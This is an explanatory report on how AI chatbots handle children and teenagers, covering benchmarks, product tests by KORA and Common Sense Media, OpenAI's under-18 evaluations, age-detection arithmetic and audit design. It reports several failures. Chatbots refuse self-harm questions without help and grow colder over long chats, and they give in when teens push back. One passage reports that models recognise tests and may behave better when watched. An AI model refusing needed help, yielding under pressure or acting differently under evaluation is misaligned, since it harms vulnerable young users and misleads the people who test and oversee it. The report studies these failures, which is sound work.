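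The judge applied the standard for young children in all three conditions, including the one where the model had no cue that the user was a child. It rated 88% of the no-cue answers a poor match for a child's stage of development, but an adult might have been happy with many of them. The 1.67 points therefore measure how far a model can adapt when it has information about the user's age, and don't show that its usual answers are dangerous.

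The judge is a weak point. Nobody calibrated its scores against human experts' scores, and it also scored a smaller DeepSeek model, which ranked first in the no-cue condition. But the gains were large and every model showed them, so the judge's preferences are unlikely to explain them all.

#### Refusals and unsafe adults

In the no-cue condition, about 84% of answers on self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance, so a 9-year-old who asked would have learned mainly that the chatbot wouldn't talk about it.

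Of 65 answers to prompts in which a parent or relative might be the one causing harm, 16 recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and only 20 explicitly suggested an adult who wasn't involved. The 14-year-old whose stepfather hits her could get the same bad advice. In a similar check, all 16 of KIDLlama's answers named a safe alternative, such as a teacher or school nurse, while none of its base model's answers did. Training can therefore correct this mistake, at least in a small sample.

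Hinting that the user was a child reduced most kinds of failure, but the share of answers with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. Simpler explanations may leave out details that are needed to make them correct.

#### Losses over longer chats

For longer conversations, another AI model played a child and asked five questions in a row in each of 100 scenarios. Human reviewers judged 70% of a sample of its messages clearly childlike and another 26% childlike with minor problems.

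Answers tended to get worse as the conversation went on. The researchers compared each model's first answer with its worst later one, and the average drop reached 0.96 points for the weakest model. This measure slightly exaggerates the decline, because the worst of four later answers will usually score below the first even if quality only varies at random. They also fitted a trend across all five answers, which avoids this bias, and still found a decline. Stronger models, including those from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, declined less.

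Stating the child's age raised the scores but didn't significantly slow the decline. Most of the decline came from generic refusals and less emotional support, rather than harmful content. A child who keeps asking about something upsetting may therefore find the chatbot getting colder.

### Teenagers and what a label can't fix

Most of the requests in this debate come from teenagers, whom KIDBench doesn't cover. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about mental health, medical advice and relationships with chatbots. An AI model then played teens aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 current models. In about half of the conversations, the tested model received an instruction giving the user's age band and rules drawn from OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. A second AI model judged the replies against 22 criteria.

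The instruction reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. A model failed a criterion if it broke it in any version of a scenario, so these rates are higher than they would be for a single conversation. The improvement was very uneven:

| Failure | No instruction | Teen instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
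| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding badly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instruction worked best where it prohibited something. Stating the user's age doesn't teach the model to recognise that a remark about giving away a guitar may be an indirect sign of suicide risk, or to follow up with a question.

Even the success on emotional dependence was mostly partial. With the instruction, 67% of results "partly met" that criterion and about 18% fully met it.

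The simulated teens also continued the same conversation in different ways. When they pushed back against a limit, mental health diagnosis failures rose by 9.9 percentage points, even with the instruction. A 14-year-old who keeps insisting that she has anorexia, or that she doesn't, may eventually get the chatbot to agree.

Mock and colleagues can't tell whether the age band or the rules helped, because the instruction combined the two. KIDBench stated only the age, so age alone makes a difference with young children, but OpenAI's rules probably helped here too. The tests ran on the underlying models, without the filters that a company might add in its own product.

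### Telling a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old

No published test appears to show whether a model treats a 13-year-old differently from a 17-year-old in the ways it should. SproutBench puts everyone from 13 to 18 in one group. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) has 100 prompts for ages 7 to 12 and 100 for ages 13 to 17. SAFE-Teen's instruction gave every teenager the same age band.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether one model behaves differently by age. The study used an AI model to simulate users aged 6 to 8, 9 to 11, 12 to 14 and 15 to 17, varying its vocabulary, message length and predictability. The four chatbots tested averaged 0.715 out of 1 with the youngest group and 0.797 with 9- to 11-year-olds. But the scoring also changed with age, using different forbidden words and weights, so the same reply could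 score differently for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The results therefore can't show whether the chatbots changed their answers with the user's age.

A better test would change only the stated age, from 13 to 17, and compare the replies. If the users ask for a plan to lose ten kilos by summer, both should get support but not a crash diet. If they ask about contraception, the facts should stay the same, but the explanation could be more detailed for the 17-year-old. If they are writing a play about a violent marriage, the 17-year-old could reasonably get more help with a grim scene. A model would fail this test if it gave both users identical answers to all three requests, or if it refused the 13-year-old more often regardless of the subject.

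A single standard for all teens can be too strict for older ones. *LUCid* counts R-rated films as unsuitable for teens, but American cinemas admit 17-year-olds to them without a parent. A model that passed the test by never recommending R-rated films to teens would be stricter with 17-year-olds than cinemas are.

Some limits may not need to change much with age. Kim and colleagues found no link between age and how human the chatbots seemed to the 11- to 15-year-olds in their experiment. That gives a developer no reason to let a chatbot act more like a friend with a 15-year-old than with an 11-year-old, though the study didn't include older teenagers.

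### Adult standards in the benchmarks

Adults designed all of these tests. A child psychologist and another reviewer trained in psychology checked KIDBench's scenarios and scoring. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) relied on researchers to judge whether its scenarios were plausible. No adolescent checked whether SAFE-Teen's simulated teens sounded real, and clinicians decided what counted as a good answer. A high score therefore means a chatbot did what these adults thought best.

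The steps that clinicians required sometimes conflict with what the teenager in the scenario wants. In SAFE-Teen, the reasoning behind several models' replies was saved. Sometimes it recorded both a risk and a decision to skip or postpone a required step, almost always because the teen had already refused it. In one case, the reasoning was that the user didn't want to tell anyone, so the model wouldn't press the point. The judge failed 68% of the replies that followed such decisions.

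If a teenager may be about to kill herself, the clinicians are right and the chatbot should ask again. But when a girl is unhappy about a friendship and has just turned down counselling, dropping the subject for a while could help her more, because she may leave if the chatbot keeps raising it. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that if they tell a professional about self-harm, the professional will call their parents. A teenager could have explained that to the test's designers, and might have suggested a better way for the chatbot to return to the subject.

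The two sides don't always disagree. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that young people wanted to customize a mental health chatbot, including how much detail it gave, but treated safety as non-negotiable. They also wanted to know who could see their data and whether a company would train on it. The five KIDBench scores behind the main reported gains don't measure any of that.

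A benchmark could have clinicians and teenagers rate the same replies and report the two scores separately. If clinicians rated an answer highly and teenagers said they would close the app, the developer would know that the advice was sound but probably wouldn't reach teenagers.

### Differentiation, one cautious standard, or exclusion

A company that doesn't trust its model to adapt can give everyone the cautious version or try to keep minors out. The example of a chatbot with a million accounts, 150,000 of them held by minors, shows who would be worse off under each choice. As before, the age check catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults.

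| Policy | Minors who get the adult version | Adults who lose something | Minors who lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers by age | 15,000 | 42,500 get the teen version | None |
| One cautious standard | None | 850,000 get the teen version | None |
| Exclusion | 15,000 | 42,500 can't get in until they appeal | 135,000 |

If a model applies one cautious standard to everyone, nobody has to send a selfie to prove their age, and minors can't avoid the protections by lying. But a 40-year-old can't get a diet plan, and a novelist can't get help with a violent scene. A single standard also works only for limits on what the model will do. An explanation written for a 9-year-old would be too simple to help most adults, so a service that admits young children still has to adapt its language to the user.

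Some rules burden adults so little that they can apply to everyone. OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence, for example, covers users of every age, so it also protects minors who haven't been identified as minors.

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests and which Fowler calls "our" institute, has made the same demand. If a product fails children in a crisis while reassuring their parents, temporarily closing it to minors may be the responsible choice.

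Teenagers who obey lose a homework tutor and a private source of health information, and may move to something worse. Without the teen instruction, failure rates in SAFE-Teen ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so which chatbot a teenager uses matters a great deal.

Differentiation can protect minors at the lowest cost to adults, but two things have to work: the age check and the model's behaviour. If the check catches a share *c* of minors, the teen version gives a suitable answer with probability *b*, and the adult version happens to give one with probability *a*, then

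$$\text{share of minors who get a suitable answer} = cb + (1-c)a$$

Suppose the age check succeeds for 90% of minors (*c*), the teen version succeeds 80% of the time (*b*) and the adult version succeeds with minors 50% of the time (*a*). (The last two figures are invented as well.) The overall success rate for minors is then 77%, compared with 80% if everyone got the teen version. Raising the age check's success rate to 95% would add only 1.5 percentage points, while raising the teen version's to 90% would add 9. On these numbers, a company that already has a decent age check would do more for minors by improving the teen version than by improving the check.

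Mistaking a minor for an adult matters more when the adult version would almost never give the minor a suitable answer, as with romantic role-play. Even a good teen version can't help a boy who never gets it. A company could require proof of adulthood for that one feature and leave the rest of the chatbot open. A 13-year-old would lose that feature but could still ask about algebra, and a 40-year-old who wanted the role-play would have to prove his age.

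## How outsiders can check what a minor receives

OpenAI's rules for under-18s rule out giving the 14-year-old a plan to lose ten kilos by summer. Her parents can read the rules, but reading them won't tell them what ChatGPT does on her account. "ChatGPT protects teenagers from crash diets" combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. A written rule exists. Anyone can check this by reading it, provided the company has published it.
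2. The model follows the rule when it has been told that the user is a minor. Checking this means sending it requests with a minor's age attached and grading the replies.
3. Real minors receive that behaviour. This also depends on how many minors the service recognises, and on what it tells the ones it doesn't.

A company can truthfully make the first two claims while many minors get the adult version.

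### From test scores to what minors get

What minors get overall is again an average of the teen and adult versions, weighted by the share of minors whom the service detects (*s*). If *a* is now the share of acceptable replies in the teen version and *b* the share in the adult version, then

$$\text{share of acceptable replies to minors} = sa + (1-s)b$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that *s* is 0.90, *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.60. The total is 0.855 + 0.060, or 91.5%. Someone who tested only the teen version would report 95%, just 3.5 points higher, but would miss that the undetected tenth of minors get nearly half of all the unacceptable replies. To raise the total to 95% by improving only the teen version, OpenAI would have to get that version to almost 99%.

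An outsider who has tested both versions but doesn't know *s* can conclude only that the total is somewhere between 60% and 95%.

All three figures must also cover the same kind of request. For facts about contraception, *a* and *b* may be almost equal, so the age check hardly matters. For romantic role-play, *b* might be as low as 0.05, and boys who want a chatbot girlfriend may be more likely than other minors to enter a false birth date. If the service detects only 60% of them, the share of acceptable replies falls to 59%, even though the teen version has not changed.

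An average over replies also doesn't show how one user's risk grows over time. If a detected minor makes ten such requests and the replies are independent, she has about a 40% chance of getting at least one unacceptable reply.

### OpenAI's under-18 evaluations

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card that describes how it tested the model. *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on 6 August with an update to ChatGPT's default models, was the first to include tests written for minors. The tests are based on difficult cases from real use, and the scores measure how well the model's replies met OpenAI's standards for teens.

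| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

Replies about eating disorders scored lowest, with nearly one in five falling short. OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases and warns against reading the scores as rates for ordinary use, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT mishandles teenagers' questions about dieting. They are more useful for comparing models.

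Even that comparison is difficult, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. It reports no statistically significant differences from the older models, but a rise from 63.5% to 80.8% on the eating disorder test would be significant with about 50 independent cases per model. Either that test is very small or OpenAI's statement is too sweeping. The card also gives one score for everyone under 18, so readers can't tell whether 13-year-olds fare worse than 17-year-olds.

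Another result in the same card shows how much results depend on the form of the test. OpenAI ran long conversations in which an AI model played a difficult user of no particular age. On self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the June model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had scored slightly higher on the under-18 self-harm test. OpenAI reports no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on live users, which is reassuring if true, but only OpenAI can see those conversations.

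In September, OpenAI reported gains in all six categories for GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, also has a section on under-18s. The August table therefore doesn't describe the models ChatGPT uses now, but it is a starting point for comparison.

OpenAI's tests are evidence about whether the model follows the rules once the user is known or presumed to be a minor. They don't measure *s*. OpenAI also wrote the standards, chose the cases and reported the results, and an outsider can't rerun the tests without the cases.

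### KORA's tests of models and apps

KORA publishes child-safety tests that anyone can inspect. Its first large comparison, which Herlin described in early 2026, covered 32 models from nine companies and 25 kinds of risk. On average, models failed in nearly half of the scenarios. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's. But OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart, so knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict its score.

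Newer models did not reliably score higher, either. OpenAI's scores rose nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell part of the way back with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. Scores fell by about 11 points over three consecutive versions of Grok, xAI's model.

The models did worst on some of the most common uses. They scored 16% on academic dishonesty, which would include the photographed algebra homework, and 27% on a child's attachment to the chatbot. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores by 14 points on emotional safety, compared with 27 points each on online and physical safety.

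These scores are for models that KORA tested directly, without the filters and instructions that a company adds to its product. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 finished apps instead. An AI model played children aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 17, typing into each app's ordinary interface. A second AI model graded each conversation 0, 1 or 2. Of the 1,144 conversations, 47% failed.

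No app got an A, one got a B, and the lowest grade was an E. Most apps responded well to explicit sexual abuse and hate speech, but missed less obvious dangers:

- Seven of the 11 advised a child on how to get closer to a man in his twenties.
- Ten accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without a word of caution.
- Eight offered no real way to report abuse to an authority that could act on it.

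KORA also made 22 checks of each app's design, including its sign-up process, settings and privacy policy, comparing a minor's account with an adult's. The apps looked safer in these checks than in the conversations. A regulator who audited only the parental controls and policies would therefore have overestimated the apps' safety.

The conversation test left each app on its default settings and set up a child's profile only if sign-up required one. For an app that never asks about age, the results are mostly evidence about *b*, the replies that an unrecognised minor gets. A low score for such an app doesn't prove that its teen mode fails.

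The two KORA tests suggest different reasons why some systems did better. Among the 32 models, the best predictor of a high score was how often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, which statistically accounted for about 77% of the variation in scores between models. Among the 11 apps, the best predictor was whether the app avoided flattering the child, and suggesting a trusted adult was a weaker predictor. With so few apps, one or two unusual ones could change the order of these predictors. The link between suggesting a trusted adult and scoring well may be partly circular, because a judge that expects a referral will give higher marks to models that make one.

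### Common Sense Media's product tests

#### Google Search at ages 11 and 15

Common Sense Media tested Google Search with accounts set to ages 11 and 15, so the results show what minors see when Google already has their age. The testers also checked over 2,100 of the sources that the AI answers cited. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, the answers failed on all five of the severe harms that Common Sense Media calls "Red Lines".

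Google replied that the queries were ambiguous and contrived, that they didn't reflect how people use Search, and that it couldn't reproduce the results. The first objection is fair if someone uses the test to estimate how often children see a bad answer, which it can't measure. The objection is much weaker against the finding about the disconnected eating disorder helpline, because anyone can check that fact without judging tone or context. KORA found Meta AI giving a teenager with anorexia a crisis line that had also been out of service since 2023.

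Results are hard to reproduce partly because the technology can give different answers to the same search. A tester can deal with this by repeating each search many times and reporting the share of bad answers. Common Sense Media considers the variation itself a fault when a child may be in crisis.

#### ChatGPT before and after the teen version

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August 2026. After ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August, the institute confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode and ran the same prompts again. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

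ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch it failed to refer teens to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should, and it fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five "Red Lines". Students could skip the tutoring in Study Mode by choosing "Show me the answer". They could also leave the Study Hours a parent had set by deleting the "@study" prefix from the message box, so the 15-year-old could abandon his Sunday evening plan at any time.

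OpenAI's score of about 98% on self-harm and the institute's finding on referrals don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's safety tests mainly check whether a reply breaks the company's policies. The institute checked whether ChatGPT offered help when it was needed, and a sympathetic reply with no dangerous content can still fail to do that.

The institute calls the launch a natural experiment and reports that some protections got worse. However, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, after much of the first round and before any of the second, so some of the change may come from the new models rather than the teen mode. The cause hardly matters to a parent deciding whether to allow ChatGPT, but OpenAI would need to know it to fix the problem.

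Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent got an alert. Fowler describes one tester, posing as a 13-year-old, who spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself, and other conversations lasted up to an hour. The only alerts came from accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

The institute also registered accounts as adults and tried to get OpenAI's age prediction to flag the user as a minor. Over many days of testing, no account was moved to the teen version, even after the tester said she was 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This is the most direct public evidence on *s*, and it is discouraging. But it can't give a detection rate for teenagers in general, because OpenAI's system relies heavily on account history, and a tester's new account lacks the months of use a real teenager's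 would have.

Funding is a possible source of bias. Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and the institute acknowledges that its funders include makers of products it tests. It says funders have no influence over the results, and it gave ChatGPT its lowest possible rating, which is evidence against favouritism towards OpenAI. The funding is still relevant when comparing its ratings of funders' products with those of their competitors.

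### What a simulated child can miss

In all these product tests, an AI model or an adult played the child. KORA had experts validate its scenarios, but acknowledges that its AI child may not talk like a real one. A real 14-year-old might send a photograph of herself, switch to asking about a friend, or type half a sentence and leave. She might never use the words "diet" or "eating disorder".

A test lasting a few minutes also can't reproduce an attachment like the 13-year-old's to his chatbot girlfriend, which grew over many nights. An account's history can change how a product behaves, as the missing parental alerts show. New accounts got no alerts and older ones did, so testers who used only one kind of account would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

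A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of this in 8.8% of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate could be quite different in conversations with a simulated teenager, but a scripted cry for help followed by four tidy questions may well look like a test.

AI judges make large tests affordable, but their mistakes can bias the results no matter how many conversations are tested. Suppose a chatbot gives bad replies in 1% of conversations, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. The reported failure rate will be about 6%. Human experts need to grade a sample of the same conversations, including some that passed, so that the testers can estimate both kinds of error.

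Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published system cards on 6 August, 3 September and 7 October, followed by the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens appeared on the same day as the October card, so a parent who reads the assessment in December is reading about a product whose models have since changed. OpenAI can also change the filters or instructions without releasing a new model.

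Testing with real minors would avoid some of these problems, but nobody should ask a 14-year-old to request a starvation diet from an AI, so simulated children will remain necessary for the most dangerous subjects.

### How many conversations are enough

KORA held four conversations per risk with each app. An app could pass all four on eating disorders, for example, and still handle the subject badly in other conversations.

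If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Conversations, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 104 | 2.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

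After four clean conversations, the app could still fail more often than not. It takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. (For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives nearly the same answer.)

A small sample is much better at exposing a serious fault. Four failures out of four would mean a true failure rate of at least 47%. If a dozen parents get no alert, alerts on accounts like theirs probably arrive less than 22% of the time, which is too rarely for parents to rely on them. KORA's overall figure of 47% is fairly precise as an average over its scenarios, with a margin of about three points. Scores for single apps are less precise, at about ten points either way, and results for a single risk in a single app are little more than anecdotes.

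More detailed results require many more conversations. Running 300 at each age from 13 to 17, in each of OpenAI's six categories, would take 9,000 conversations for one version of one chatbot. A team of human testers would struggle to do that, but an AI playing the teen could. Mock and colleagues ran more than 32,000 conversations that way for SAFE-Teen. The conversations also have to vary. Asking for the same diet plan 300 times measures the failure rate for that one message and reveals little about how the chatbot would respond if the girl mentioned a ballet audition instead.

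### What stronger checking would take

#### Error rates by age

When the teen version launched, Common Sense Media asked OpenAI how well it detects teens who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to reach a parent, and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. An auditor would also want to know what share of teens the system misses at each age from 13 to 17, what share of adults it wrongly flags as teens, and how OpenAI established users' true ages.

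These are counts, so a company could release them without showing anyone a conversation. It could also publish how many 14-year-olds its age prediction misses without explaining how they were missed, which might help other minors get round it.

Outsiders could estimate some of this without the company's help by recruiting teenagers through schools, confirming their ages, and asking each whether their own account is in the teen version. If 12% of teenage users were not in the teen version, a survey of 300 volunteers would usually give an estimate between about 8% and 16%. Teenagers whose parents have signed a consent form are probably less likely than others to have lied about their age, so the estimate would tend to be too low.

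Someone also has to decide in advance what result would be acceptable, because a company that picks the threshold after seeing its results can always pass. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* asks what accuracy is good enough when an error means treating a 13-year-old as an adult, and how teens, parents or regulators could contest a classification.

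#### Conversations from real minors

Only real conversations can show what minors ask and what they get back. Herlin wants companies to share anonymised usage data, which would also let researchers follow how children's reliance on AI develops over time. Teenagers could donate their own chat logs too, as some Character.AI users did for Yu and colleagues.

Removing names doesn't make such logs anonymous. A girl who writes about her stepfather, her school and her ballet class may be easy to identify, and her stepfather hasn't agreed to appear in a study. Stored conversations can also end up with a company the user has never dealt with. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a $10 million bid for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories, on terms that depend on transferring the records without asking users again.

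Cha and colleagues warn that requiring a parent's consent would exclude many of the teenagers at highest risk from a study. If teenagers choose which chats to donate, they will probably leave out the ones that embarrass them, which may be the ones that matter most. The study also needs a plan for getting help to a participant if a researcher finds, for example, that a 14-year-old wrote about suicide last night. Researchers have to tell participants about that plan before they agree to take part.

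A less intrusive design would leave the conversations with the company. An auditor could write the grading instructions, and the company could apply them to chats from minors who had agreed and share only the totals. The auditor would still need to verify that the company had graded a fair sample, perhaps by inspecting a few hundred conversations on the company's premises. This design wouldn't cover minors the company hasn't identified, unless some of the volunteers with confirmed ages let the auditor include their accounts.

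#### Repeated tests with some questions kept back

A single assessment provides little information about a product that changes every month. Testers could rerun the same conversations after each model release and at fixed intervals in between. They would also need new conversations, because developers can train models to pass known tests. KORA publishes its conversations and method, which lets critics look for mistakes but also lets developers train for the test. Publishing half the scenarios and keeping the rest secret until the next round would preserve most of the benefits of both openness and secrecy.

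#### What companies and laws provide now

| Evidence | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | OpenAI publishes its rules for under-18s | Comparable detail from several competitors |
| Replies to a known minor | OpenAI's system cards; tests by KORA and Common Sense Media | OpenAI's cases and their number; results for each age |
| Share of minors detected | A press report of a 12% miss rate at OpenAI | Published rates, by age and kind of account |
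| Parental alerts | The institute's tests on a few accounts | Missed alerts, false alerts and delays |
| Replies that real minors get | Companies' internal monitoring | Any consented sample open to an independent auditor |
| Repeated testing | OpenAI's tests of new models; one before-and-after test by the institute | A fixed schedule and an independent tester |

OpenAI publishes its under-18 rules and test scores voluntarily and could stop, though it has promised to keep measuring and publishing what it learns about teens. In June, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) proposed an international institute to strengthen safeguards and standards for young people. Such an institute could set common tests, but it would need a right to see companies' error rates to find out what happens to minors whom the age checks miss.

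Existing laws give outsiders only part of what they need. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit, and lets approved researchers request data about risks to minors. The Act covers Google Search, but it covers a standalone chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service. In Britain, Ofcom can demand information from companies under the Online Safety Act, though that information doesn't automatically become public. California's Adam's Law will make operators test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but a chatbot with a clear settings menu could pass that test and still give the 14-year-old her diet plan.

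Courts can also order changes, as one in New Mexico did with Meta, but someone still has to check that new controls work. TechRepublic describes a November 2025 test of ChatGPT's earlier parental controls by the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit. The institute used a simulated teen account and found that some controls took effect late and that the account could still reach risky content. OpenAI still warns parents that changes to the controls may not apply immediately, and that some affect only new conversations. An auditor therefore has to record both the setting and when a parent changed it. Otherwise, a chat that began before the change may make a working control look broken.
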